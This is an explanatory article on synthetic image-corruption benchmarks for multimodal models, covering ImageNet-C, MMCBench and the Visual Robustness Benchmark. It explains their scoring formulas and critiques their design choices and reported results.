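# Synthetic image-corruption benchmarks for visual question answering and captioning in multimodal models

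## What a common-corruption suite measures

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use such models to answer questions about pictures (visual question answering, or VQA) and to describe pictures in free text (captioning). Developers mostly test them on clean, sharp images, but cameras and networks in ordinary use deliver pictures that are noisy, out of focus, fogged or heavily compressed. Damage of this kind, which arises without an attacker, is called common corruption. Since 2023 several research groups have built test suites that reproduce it in software and measure how much worse the models do. Each suite uses the same corruptions, strengths, questions or images, and scoring rules for every model.

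### ImageNet-C

The design comes from a test for image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of damage to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
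|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | bad focus, a pane of frosted glass, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, haze, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | lighting, local stretching, enlargement of a small image, lossy compression |

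Photometric corruptions, such as noise and brightness changes, alter pixel values without moving the pixels. Spatial corruptions, such as elastic stretching and zoom blur, move or resample pixels.

Each corruption type comes at five severity levels, so the dataset holds 75 damaged versions of each validation image. A corruption is a function $c(x, s)$ that takes an image $x$ and a severity level $s$ from 1 to 5 and returns a damaged image of the same scene. For Gaussian noise, a higher $s$ means larger random changes to the pixels. The damage ranges from barely noticeable to severe enough to ruin the image. The function also includes randomness where appropriate, so each foggy image gets its own fog.

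Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because a model trained on them would appear more robust than it is. They supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. This rule is hard to apply to multimodal models because their training images come largely from the web, where blur and JPEG artefacts are common.

The aim was to measure average performance. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a set of corruptions $C$, Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

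$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

the chance of a right answer averaged over corruptions. Work on adversarial attacks studies a different quantity,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

the chance of a right answer under the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker can find within a budget $b$. The attacker tailors $\delta$ to one particular classifier. Fog falls on every model alike. A high score on a common-corruption suite is therefore no assurance against an attacker, and a model that an attacker can fool may still cope well with fog.

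The average in the definition weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Nobody supplied those frequencies, and the published scores give all 15 types and all five levels equal weight. Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) restate the definition for question answering in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* and also average with equal weights. A suite's score is therefore the mean over a list of corruptions its designers chose, which may be far from the mix of damage that a given camera produces.

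### Three ways to score the damage

The simplest score is the accuracy drop. Write $A_{\text{clean}}$ for the share of questions a model answers correctly on uncorrupted images and $A_{\text{corr}}$ for the share on corrupted ones:

$$\text{accuracy drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corr}}.$$

A model that falls from 80% to 68% has an accuracy drop of 12 percentage points. The relative drop divides by the starting point:

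$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corr}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A model that falls from 80% to 68% loses 12 points, which is a relative drop of 12/80, or 15%. A weaker model that falls from 40% to 30% loses only 10 points, but its relative drop is 25%. The two scores rank the models in opposite orders, so saying that a model "lost 12%" means little unless the reader knows which score is meant.

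Mean corruption error (mCE) is the score that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced. It works with errors and brings in a reference model, AlexNet, an early neural network that misclassifies 43.5% of clean ImageNet images. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ under corruption $c$ at level $s$, then

$$CE^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

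and mCE is the mean of this ratio over the 15 corruption types. Suppose there were only two types. Under fog a new model errs on 40% of images on average and the reference model on 80%, a ratio of 50%. Under changed brightness the figures are 24% and 40%, a ratio of 60%. The mCE is 55%. The division stops the harshest corruptions from dominating the mean: AlexNet's own average error runs from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise.

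mCE counts all of a model's errors on corrupted images, including those it would also make on clean ones, so it can improve just because the model got better in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50, a much stronger network than AlexNet, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more.

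Their figures for Gaussian noise, averaged over the five levels, show how much hangs on the choice of score:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy under noise | 11.4% | about 29% |
| Accuracy drop | 45 points | about 47 points |
| Relative drop | 80% | about 62% |
| Corruption error | 100% | 80% |

AlexNet does very slightly better on the accuracy drop and far worse on the other two measures. Its accuracy on clean images was lower to begin with, and it lost most of that accuracy on corrupted images.

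Mean corruption error (mCE) is hard to use with multimodal models. Ishmam and colleagues point out that it is based on top-1 error (the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong), which does not fit how researchers score open-ended answers, and that it requires a reference model the field agrees on.

### From pixels to tokens

A classifier in the ImageNet-C tradition receives a small image of fixed size, but a multimodal model puts the image through several steps before any language processing begins. It resizes the image and cuts it into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A neural network called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a smaller component, the projector, converts these into tokens, the units in which the language model also receives words. The language model then reads the image tokens and the question together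 and writes its answer one token at a time. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) treats this process as a causal chain in which detail can disappear at several points. Models differ in how they resize images. Older ones such as LLaVA-1.5 shrink every image to one fixed size, some cut a large image into tiles and add a thumbnail of the whole, and others keep the original size unless the image would need more tokens than the model allows.

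The resizing matters because a suite usually damages the image file, and the model then shrinks the damaged file. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes some noise, and it also narrows any blur. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude models on the standard tier reduce a 1920×1080 image to 1456×819, while those on the high-resolution tier take it at full size. A blur 4 pixels wide in the file is therefore about 3 pixels wide for standard-tier models and still 4 pixels wide for high-resolution models, so one severity level stands for two amounts of damage. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, scales the blur to the size of the original image so that blurring before resizing is comparable to blurring after it.

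Resampling can also change a model's answers without removing any information the question depends on. Schild and de Melo enlarged test images by interpolation, which adds no information either. Several models did better at 1.5 times the original size and then declined, while others got worse with any enlargement. One likely reason is that enlargement moves content relative to patch boundaries, so a letter that sat inside one patch may now straddle two. Spatial corruptions can also move content across patch boundaries, so they may lower a model's accuracy for reasons that have little to do with how bad the image looks to a person.

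### When the output is an answer or a caption

ImageNet-C has 1,000 possible labels and no question text, so a classifier that cannot see the picture gets almost nothing right. In visual question answering, a model can sometimes answer correctly without the image, because the wording of the question gives the answer away or because the model learned the relevant fact in training. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text score 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of expert-level questions, and it attributes these scores to both causes. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports a similar text-only score, 52.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMMU's multiple-choice questions.

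The no-image baseline, a model's accuracy without the image, limits how much a corruption can lower its score. If a model scores 70% with the image and 50% without it, a corruption that wipes out the image should lower the score by about 20 points, and by more only if the corrupted image misleads the model. A small drop on such a test is therefore weak evidence about how well the model sees. Some questions do require the image. On the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models score 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it.

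Answer options also raise the accuracy a model can get by guessing, from close to zero in free text to 25% with four options. If corruption reduces a model with 65% clean accuracy to random guessing, its accuracy falls by about 40 points on the multiple-choice version and nearly 65 on the free-text version, with the same images and corruptions. A model can also score above chance without seeing the image. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), where chance is 20%, one model given no images answered every item correctly on a task with a fixed answer layout.

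Even questions that do depend on the image may need only a rough impression of it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on three question sets, including POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture. Without an image, the models scored near chance. When the researchers blacked out part of the image or mixed in strong noise, accuracy fell far less than the damage would suggest. When they blacked out the object in question, Qwen3-VL-8B still said "yes" for 94% of the objects that were present, down from 99%, presumably because the surrounding scene made the object likely. The models' internal preference for "yes" over "no" did shrink, but often not enough to change the answer, and accuracy does not register a shift that leaves the answer unchanged.

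Free text is hard to score. On the VQAv2 question set, a short answer usually gets full credit if at least three of several human annotators gave the same answer. Captions have no single right answer. The older method measures their word overlap with human-written captions, using formulas such as BLEU and CIDEr. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *R-Bench* that these formulas can give a fuller and better caption a lower score, and they use a language model to grade the text instead.

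Another approach measures self-consistency, which requires no correct caption. It compares the output on the corrupted image with either the clean image or the output on the clean image. This takes little effort and measures change directly. But a model that gives the same wrong description twice gets a perfect score, so Li and colleagues do not count similarity alone as robustness. Their objection is reasonable, though self-consistency is still informative alongside a measure of how good the clean captions were.

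### From ImageNet-C to the multimodal suites

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced ImageNet-C in July 2018, and a 2019 version later replaced the paper. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced MMRobustness, which extended this testing to models that combine images and text. MMRobustness uses the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, speckle noise from ImageNet-C's spare set, and a stylisation that repaints the image in another texture. It applies each of these 17 types at five levels and also includes 16 ways of damaging text.

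Most of the models were older types that predate language-model assistants. These models, including CLIP, ViLT, ALBEF and BLIP, match images to sentences or perform one task they were trained for. A later revision added LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, but only for captioning. Four of the five tasks used corrupted images: finding the image that fits a sentence or the reverse, judging statements about pairs of images, deciding whether an image supports a sentence, and captioning. VQA was not one of the five tasks. Li and colleagues list it for this suite in their table of earlier suites, but Qiu and colleagues name it as future work.

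The MultiModal Impact score is the relative drop in whatever measure a task uses. For image-text retrieval on Flickr30K photographs, it ranged from 6.5% for CLIP to 24.2% for TCL, both without further training on the task. Zoom blur did the most harm for most models and tasks, although pixelation reduced TCL's retrieval performance slightly more. When captioning corrupted images, BLIP described a tabby kitten as a woman or a dog.

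Glass blur and brightness had the smallest effect. The glass blur result is surprising because ResNet-50 misclassified nearly three quarters of the ImageNet-C images with that corruption. Image size is one possible explanation, since a blur with a fixed width in pixels degrades a larger image less. A corruption's rank on one suite is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

Researchers then began testing general-purpose assistants that accept images. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) introduced MMCBench in January 2024, which measures self-consistency across more than 100 models that work with text, images or speech. The Visual Robustness Benchmark of Ishmam and colleagues brought graded corruptions to VQA in the same year, and R-Bench added corruptions that its makers produced in front of a real camera. In November 2025, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025)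 presented Bench-C in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. It has 19 corruption types and uses questions chosen because corruption changes the models' predictions on them. They found that mild corruption sometimes raises accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) followed in March 2026 with a wider range of geometric and resampling changes and a direct measure of how much the image contributes to a model's score.

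## MMCBench: captioning corrupted images

In *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues had models caption corrupted images and measured how well each caption matched the uncorrupted original. Captioning is the only one of MMCBench's four tasks that takes images as input; the others are text-to-image, text-to-speech and speech-to-text.

MMCBench counts 39 models in its captioning part, but its ranking has 38 entries, from small captioning networks to 2023 assistants such as LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM. Where a model had several saved versions, the ranking shows the best result. Newer models have long overtaken all of these, so the ranking is now only of historical interest. The scoring method is still worth examining because it shows how hard it is to measure robustness without a correct answer to compare against.

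### The corruptions and their two strengths

Zhang and colleagues took the corruptions from two software libraries. One builds on ImageNet-C, and the other, imgaug, is a general toolkit for altering images.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom, Gaussian |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog |
| Digital | brightness, contrast, pixelation, JPEG, spatter, saturation, gamma |
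| Arithmetic | cutout, salt and pepper, coarse dropout |
| Geometric | scaling, rotation, shear, piecewise affine, jigsaw |
| Edge | Canny |

The paper mentions 29 corruptions but lists only 28. The missing one is probably elastic stretching, since the list contains every other ImageNet-C corruption, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning.

Some of the added corruptions are very different from anything a camera produces. Cutout and coarse dropout blank out parts of the picture, jigsaw cuts it into tiles and moves them around, and Canny edge detection picks out the outlines of objects. These may still be useful stress tests, but every corruption has equal weight in the final score, so a caption of a shuffled picture counts as much as a caption of a JPEG with visible artefacts.

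Each corruption comes in two strengths, light and heavy. Neither the paper nor the front page of the code repository, sail-sg's *MMCBench*, gives a noise variance, blur width or ImageNet-C level for either strength. Matching "heavy" to a severity level in another suite requires reading the code or comparing the images with ones of known severity.

javyduck released the corrupted images from *MMCBench* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. They come in four files, one for each combination of corruption strength (light or heavy) and image set (hard or random). People who use these files test on the same fog and noise, whereas running the corruption software again could produce different versions. All images in the experiments measure 384×384 pixels, which removes one source of variation, although models may still resize them differently.

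### Two similarity scores

Both of the suite's scores rely on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into lists of numbers (vectors). CLIP's training pushes the vector of a picture towards the vector of a caption that fits it. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

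For the main score, the model captions the corrupted image, and CLIP then compares that caption with the clean image. Write $m$ for the model, $c$ for a corruption, $I$ for CLIP's image network and $T$ for its text network. Over 1,000 images and 29 corruptions the score is

$$S_{\text{image}}=100\sum_{c=1}^{29}\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\cos\big(I(x_i),\,T(m(c(x_i)))\big).$$

The inner sum gives the average similarity under one corruption. Adding the 29 averages and multiplying by 100 gives a score with a nominal maximum of 2,900. The paper calls this score cross-modal self-consistency because it compares a text with an image.

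CogVLM came first. On the hard images, it scored 815 under heavy corruption and 887 under light corruption. Divided by 2,900, these totals give mean similarities of about 0.28 and 0.31.

Mean similarity ranges from 0.12 to 0.31 across all models and columns in the ranking, so a score of 0.28 does not mean 28% of a perfect performance. Under heavy corruption, CogVLM leads second-placed InstructBLIP by 815 to 760, a difference of about 0.02 in mean similarity.

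The second score compares two captions by the same model, one of the clean image and one of the corrupted image:

$$S_{\text{caption}}=100\sum_{c=1}^{29}\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\cos\big(T(m(x_i)),\,T(m(c(x_i)))\big).$$

It also has a maximum of 2,900, and models score much higher on it. The leader, InstructBLIP with a 13-billion-parameter language model, scored 2,017 on hard images under heavy corruption, a mean of 0.70. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding where they could, which means the model always picks the most probable next token. This matters for the second score because if a model chose its words partly at random, its two captions would differ even if the image were undamaged.

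The ranking has four columns, for hard and random images under heavy and light corruption. It has no column for clean images, although the researchers could have made one by comparing each model's clean caption with the clean picture. Without it, readers can't calculate how much corruption lowers a model's score. CogVLM's 0.31 under light corruption might be as high as it ever scores, or well below its normal level.

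The table does allow a comparison of light and heavy corruption. CogVLM's score on hard images falls by 8% between the two, and InstructBLIP's falls by 27% with the Flan T5 XL language model. These figures need care too, because the smallest fall, 3%, belongs to OpenFlamingo with the MPT 7B language model, which is close to the bottom of the ranking. According to the paper, that language model was not trained to follow instructions and sometimes failed to do so. If a model's captions are already poor under light corruption, its score has little room to fall under heavy corruption.

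### How three small models chose the hard images

The researchers started from 3 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of visually appealing images from the web. They drew 1,000 at random and selected another 1,000 whose captions were unstable under corruption.

Three small captioning models, ViT-GPT2, BLIP Base and GIT Base, supplied the captions. They described each picture clean and then under the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3. The researchers compared the captions and computed

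$$\text{inconsistency}(x)=1-\text{average}\,\cos(\text{clean caption},\ \text{corrupted caption}).$$

If the captions for a picture's corrupted versions have an average similarity of 0.4 to those for the clean version, the picture's inconsistency is 0.6. The hard set is an extreme sample, made up of the 1,000 pictures with the highest inconsistency, or about one in 3,000.

ViT-GPT2, BLIP Base and GIT Base also appear in the ranking. They were therefore tested on pictures that the researchers had chosen because these very models gave unstable captions. The image scores under heavy corruption suggest how much this matters:

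| Model | Random images | Hard images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-GPT2 (helped select) | 503 | 357 | −29% |
| BLIP Base (helped select) | 645 | 468 | −27% |
| GIT Base (helped select) | 630 | 468 | −26% |
| Unidiffuser | 682 | 539 | −21% |
| BLIP Large | 692 | 558 | −19% |
| GIT Large | 696 | 581 | −17% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 788 | 736 | −7% |
| CogVLM | 841 | 815 | −3% |

The three models used for the selection lose the most. This must be partly because weaker models are more fragile in general, since Unidiffuser played no part in the selection and still loses 21%. But the larger versions of BLIP and GIT lose clearly less than the small ones, as one would expect if the selection had picked out the small models' own weak points. The overall ranking averages the four columns, so hard images make up half of it.

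The hard images are barely harder for the better models. Under light corruption, eight entries, including CogVLM and all four versions of InstructBLIP, score slightly higher on the hard set than on the random one. Zhang and colleagues say that scores on the hard images are significantly lower at the same level of corruption, and they take this as proof that the selection worked, but this is not true of these eight entries. Scores on the uncorrupted images would again help, because they would show whether CLIP gives the hard images higher similarities to begin with.

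The bias also affects one of the paper's main findings, that models built on a large language model consistently do better than those without one. The advantage is much less consistent on random images. Under light corruption, BLIP Large, which has no large language model, scores 774 on these images, ahead of two models that have one, mPLUG-Owl at 770 and LLaMA-Adapter v2 at 759. The highest-scoring models do have large language models, but they also differ from the small captioners in their vision encoders and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the language model's contribution. Size made little difference among the models with large language models. InstructBLIP's 7-billion-parameter version scored higher than its 13-billion-parameter version on the image score but lower on the caption score.

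Choosing images by instability has another problem. If a small model can't tell what a picture shows, its caption for the clean image is a guess, and each corruption may produce a different guess. The picture then counts as hard even though corruption is not the main source of trouble. Something similar happened in the text-to-image part of MMCBench, where the selection rule gave two thirds of its weight to instability and mostly selected captions of diagrams, charts and posters. The researchers then added a filter for visual appeal. For the captioning part, they started with appealing pictures, which probably reduces the problem without removing it.

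### When a stable caption is a bad one

On the caption score, a model that always repeated its own mistakes would get the full 2,900 points.

The MMCBench results contain a milder case. These are mean similarities on the random images, where the selection of hard pictures plays no role:

| Model | Clean image and new caption, heavy | Same, light | Old and new caption, heavy | Same, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
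| CogVLM | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| InstructBLIP, 13B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| ViT-GPT2 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

ViT-GPT2 is second to last in the main ranking, and its captions match the images far less well than CogVLM's. Under light corruption, however, its captions for the original and corrupted images agree with each other slightly better than CogVLM's do. CogVLM ranks first on the image score but only 21st on the caption score.

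Caption length may explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues prompted the models that include a large language model to "Describe this image as detailed as possible", and a long description has more details that can change from one caption to the next. A model could therefore lose points on the caption score for mentioning a minor object in one caption but not the other, even if both were accurate.

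A score like this rewards repeated mistakes, so Li and colleagues include the quality of the answer on the clean image in their relative score. Zhang and colleagues had already noted the same weakness. In the text-to-image part of their suite, for example, Lafite, an older image generator, ranked first of 27 models for how similar its images were to one another but second to last for how well they matched the captions.

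Zhang and colleagues had named the same weakness themselves, and the text-to-image part of their suite contains an example. Lafite, an older image generator, ranked first of 27 models for how similar its images were to one another but second to last for how well they matched the captions.

This is a good reason to rank models by the image score, as the paper does. A caption that is wrong for both versions of a picture scores low, however stable it is, because it does not fit the picture. ViT-GPT2, which ranks near the bottom, is an example. Li and colleagues criticize the measure of agreement between outputs and do not discuss the image score separately.

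The image score resolves only part of the objection, though, because it mixes caption quality with robustness to corruption. A model that fell from 0.31 on clean images to 0.25 on corrupted ones would get the same MMCBench score as one that stayed at 0.25 on both, although corruption harmed only the first. The score also depends on how CLIP rates the match between a caption and a picture. The CLIP model used was trained on LAION-2B, and the test pictures also come from a LAION collection, so some of them may have been in its training data.

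MiniGPT-v2 came last on both scores. A footnote in the paper attributes its result on the image score to a tendency to avoid captioning corrupted images. CLIP gives refusals a low similarity because they have little in common with the picture's content. Declining may be better than inventing a scene when nobody could make out the picture, but the score doesn't account for this. It is a failure when the picture has only light noise.

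The scores leave some doubt about the footnote's explanation. If corruption caused the refusals, MiniGPT-v2 should caption many of the refused images when the corruption is lighter. But its score on random images rises by only 6% from heavy to light corruption, about the same as CogVLM's 5%. Even light corruption may be enough to trigger refusals, or the model's captions may fit clean images poorly too. A score on clean images would have helped to settle this.

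### Captions scored against human descriptions

The older alternative is to compare a model's captions with ones that people wrote. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, has several human captions for each picture. CIDEr counts the short word sequences that a model's caption shares with them and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection. Scores can exceed 100. Repeating the same wrong caption doesn't help a model, because the caption has to resemble what people wrote about the picture. But CIDEr would be a poor fit for MMCBench, which asks for as much detail as possible, because a fuller caption can score lower than a plain one.

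Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) mainly studied deliberate attacks in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, but they also used CIDEr to test captioning under common corruptions. They replaced the vision encoder in the LLaVA-1.5 design with others, including several trained on attacked images. On clean COCO images, the version with the ordinary CLIP encoder scored 121.3. The version with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder trained at large scale on attacked image-text pairs, scored 120.3, and one with a smaller encoder trained only on attacked ImageNet images scored 77.3. Making an encoder resistant to attacks can thus reduce caption quality greatly or hardly at all, depending on how it was trained.

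For common corruptions they ran COCO captioning at five severity levels, along with two question-answering sets. They summarise the damage as

$$\text{average drop}=\frac{S_1-S_5}{S_1}\times 100,$$

where $S_1$ is the score at the mildest level and $S_5$ the score at the most severe. The starting point is therefore an image that already has some damage. Whatever a model loses between the clean image and level 1 does not appear in the result, and neither do levels 2 to 4.

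Two invented models show what can go wrong:

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 5 | Drop from level 1 | Drop from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 115 | 69 | 40% | 42.5% |
| Model B | 120 | 60 | 54 | 10% | 55% |

Model B loses half its score at the first touch of corruption and writes worse captions than model A at both levels, yet its reported drop is only a quarter as large. If $d$ is the drop from level 1 as a fraction and $S_0$ the clean score, the relative drop from the clean image is

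$$1-(1-d)\,\frac{S_1}{S_0}.$$

The two measures agree only when level 1 corruption does not lower the score. Comparing these percentages with the relative drops from other suites requires converting them first, using the clean score for the same images.

Malik and colleagues also tested the effect of random noise, which they used as a defence against attacks, on clean images. It left the captioning and question-answering performance of the ordinary CLIP version largely intact. Gaussian noise, one of the two kinds they used, is also a standard common corruption. Their explanation is that moderate noise shifts the encoder's output for a clean picture only slightly, so the language model still receives much the same information. An earlier study, *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), also ran COCO captioning under common corruptions. It reports stronger generalisation for a LLaVA model whose vision encoder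 had undergone large-scale training against attacks, which suggests that such training need not make a model worse at handling ordinary damage.

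## The Visual Robustness Benchmark: question answering on VQAv2

Ishmam and colleagues released the Visual Robustness Benchmark in July 2024 and published it at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025. Unlike MMCBench, it has correct answers to check model outputs against and gives scores for clean images. It uses 3,000 photographs from VQAv2 with about 16,000 question-answer pairs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* introduced VQAv2 in 2016 to stop models from doing well on the wording of questions alone. Each question comes with two similar photographs that have different answers.

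The benchmark applies 14 corruptions at five severity levels, which gives 70 corrupted versions of each photograph and 210,000 in total. Eleven of the corruptions come from ImageNet-C's main list, leaving out glass blur, motion blur, frost and fog. The other three (speckle noise, saturation and spatter) come from ImageNet-C's extra set. The severity settings follow ImageNet-C and the imgaug library, but the paper doesn't list the parameter values.

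Ishmam and colleagues tested six models. ViLT, BLIP and VLE are older networks trained specifically to answer VQAv2 questions. Plug-and-Play VQA (PNP) combines ready-made parts in a chain, without such training. One version of the paper covers only these four models, and the supplement to the conference version adds the assistant LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

### How VQA accuracy gives credit

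Ten people answered each question. If $n$ of them gave the same answer as the model, the model's credit is

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right).$$

A model's answer earns a third of a point if one annotator gave it and a full point if three or more did. *VQA* (2015), which introduced this measure, converts answers to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles before checking for an exact match. A correct sentence earns nothing if the annotators wrote one word, so *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on LLaVA-1.5, notes that the model's wordier predecessor is hard to evaluate on VQAv2.

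*Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) describes a stricter variant that leaves out each annotator in turn and averages the ten results, so an answer with three matches scores 0.9 instead of 1. Ishmam and colleagues give the simple formula, without this averaging.

Partial credit reduces the measured effect of corruption on yes/no questions. If eight annotators said "yes" and two said "no", a model that switches from "yes" to "no" on a foggy image keeps two thirds of its credit. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) found that always answering "yes" scored 71% on the yes/no questions of the first VQA dataset. VQAv2's paired photographs reduce that kind of guessing but don't remove it. In *Plug-and-Play VQA*, Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022) gave a text-only model the VQAv2 questions with no description of the image, and it scored 33.4%. ViLT or LLaVA might score higher or lower without an image,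 but this result suggests that the floor on this test is well above zero.

### The drops

The reported relative drops are 7.9% for ViLT, 9.2% for BLIP, 10.2% for VLE and 31.2% for PNP. These are too low for a reader who wants to know what happens on corrupted images. The paper defines its averages over levels 1 to 5, but the printed figures match the supplement's level-by-level errors only if the clean images count as a sixth level. Without them every drop grows by a fifth:

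| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy, levels 1–5 | Accuracy drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 71.3% | 64.6% | 6.7 | 9.4% |
| BLIP | 78.2% | 69.5% | 8.7 | 11.1% |
| VLE | 77.1% | 67.7% | 9.4 | 12.2% |
| PNP | 64.8% | 40.5% | 24.3 | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 78.3% | 70.5% | 7.8 | 10.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 79.8% | 71.1% | 8.7 | 11.0% |

Shot noise and zoom blur do the most harm. In the four-model table, they reduce accuracy by 24.9% and 24.0% of its clean value, followed by snow at 16.8%. Brightness does the least harm, at 8.3%. At level 5, shot noise lowers VLE's accuracy to 39.4%, not far above the text-only model's score.

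The supplement also breaks accuracy down by question type. It gives no clean scores for each type, so readers can compare corruptions but can't calculate drops in accuracy. Changed saturation leaves accuracy on "What color is" questions at 0.597, the lowest figure for any corruption except shot noise, but it is the second mildest corruption on "How many" questions. Elastic stretching and pixelation do the least harm on colour questions, and zoom blur does the most on counting. Averaging over all questions hides these differences, and the ranking of corruptions would be different in a set with more colour questions.

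Models lose some points without making an error. Ishmam and colleagues left out grayscale images because removing the colour makes the human answers wrong. A green tree becomes grey, but a model that guesses "green" still gets full credit. Strongly altered saturation must cause the same problem to some degree. Ishmam and colleagues also accept that the heaviest corruption makes a few questions unanswerable even for people, though they think this is rare, and they kept the original answers throughout.

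### PNP's clean score

PNP works in three steps. A BLIP network finds the parts of the image most relevant to the question, another BLIP network writes captions of those parts, and a language model answers from the captions without receiving the image. A corrupted image could cause errors in the first step that carry through to the answer. The paper interprets the result in roughly this way, but cautions that one model can't represent all systems that lack task-specific training.

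The numbers don't look like a chain breaking under strain. Averaged over the levels as the paper does it, PNP scores between 0.418 and 0.460 under every corruption, against 0.648 on clean images. The level-by-level errors are stranger still:

| Change in accuracy (points) | PNP | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean to brightness, level 1 | −21.8 | 0 to −1.0 |
| Clean to level 1, all corruptions | −22.7 | −1.6 to −3.9 |
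| Level 1 to level 5, all corruptions | −3.8 | −11.0 to −14.8 |

PNP loses a third of its accuracy to a level 1 change in brightness that hardly affects any other model, but it loses very little more by level 5 and is the steadiest of the six models over that range. Fragile captions seem an unlikely cause, because they should make accuracy keep falling as the damage becomes more severe. PNP's visual parts are also BLIP networks, and the BLIP model in the same table loses one point on the same images.

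A more likely explanation is that the clean and corrupted figures come from different versions of PNP. Tiong and colleagues published four sizes. The largest, with an 11-billion-parameter language model, scored 64.8% on VQAv2's test-dev questions, exactly the clean score in the benchmark. But the benchmark lists PNP at 223 million parameters, the size of the language model in the smallest version. That version scored 55.2% on test-dev and 54.3% on the validation questions. If the corrupted runs used the small model, about 10 of the 22 points lost at level 1 are due to the change of model rather than to corruption.

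The remaining 12 or so points must have another cause, which may be settings that use less compute. PNP normally generates 100 captions per question, which would come to 112 million captions for 70 damaged versions of 16,000 questions. In Tiong and colleagues' own tests of the 3-billion-parameter version, cutting the number to five lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and a less varied way of generating captions lowered it by about 7. Ishmam and colleagues don't confirm using such settings, so this explanation is a guess. Still, the 31% figure is poor evidence that modular systems are fragile. Measuring how much accuracy PNP loses would require running the same model with the same settings on undamaged images.

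Like PNP's, the clean scores of ViLT and BLIP match published ones. ViLT's 71.3% agrees with the 71.26% in *ViLT* (2021), and BLIP's 78.2% with the 78.24% in *BLIP* (2022). Both published scores are for test-dev, where researchers submit answers to a server for marking. A fresh run on 3,000 other photographs would normally differ by a few tenths of a point. VLE's score does differ, at 77.1% against the 77.6% on iFLYTEK's *VLE* page, and so does the larger LLaVA-1.5's, at 79.8% against 80.0% in *SVIT* (2023). The clean scores of ViLT, BLIP and PNP may therefore be copies from the literature.

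This probably matters little for ViLT. Its error under the mildest brightness change equals its clean error, as expected if the clean figure suits these images. However, its error is slightly lower than the clean figure under mild pixelation, JPEG compression and spatter. BLIP's lowest error at level 1 is a full point above its clean error, so its drop may be slightly too large.

Some models may also have already seen the photographs. The benchmark doesn't specify which part of VQAv2 it used, and ViLT and VLE were both trained on the training and validation questions, whose answers are public. If the benchmark used either part, memory could help these models with damaged photographs. But ViLT's accuracy on mildly damaged images is hardly above its published test score, which is evidence against a large effect.

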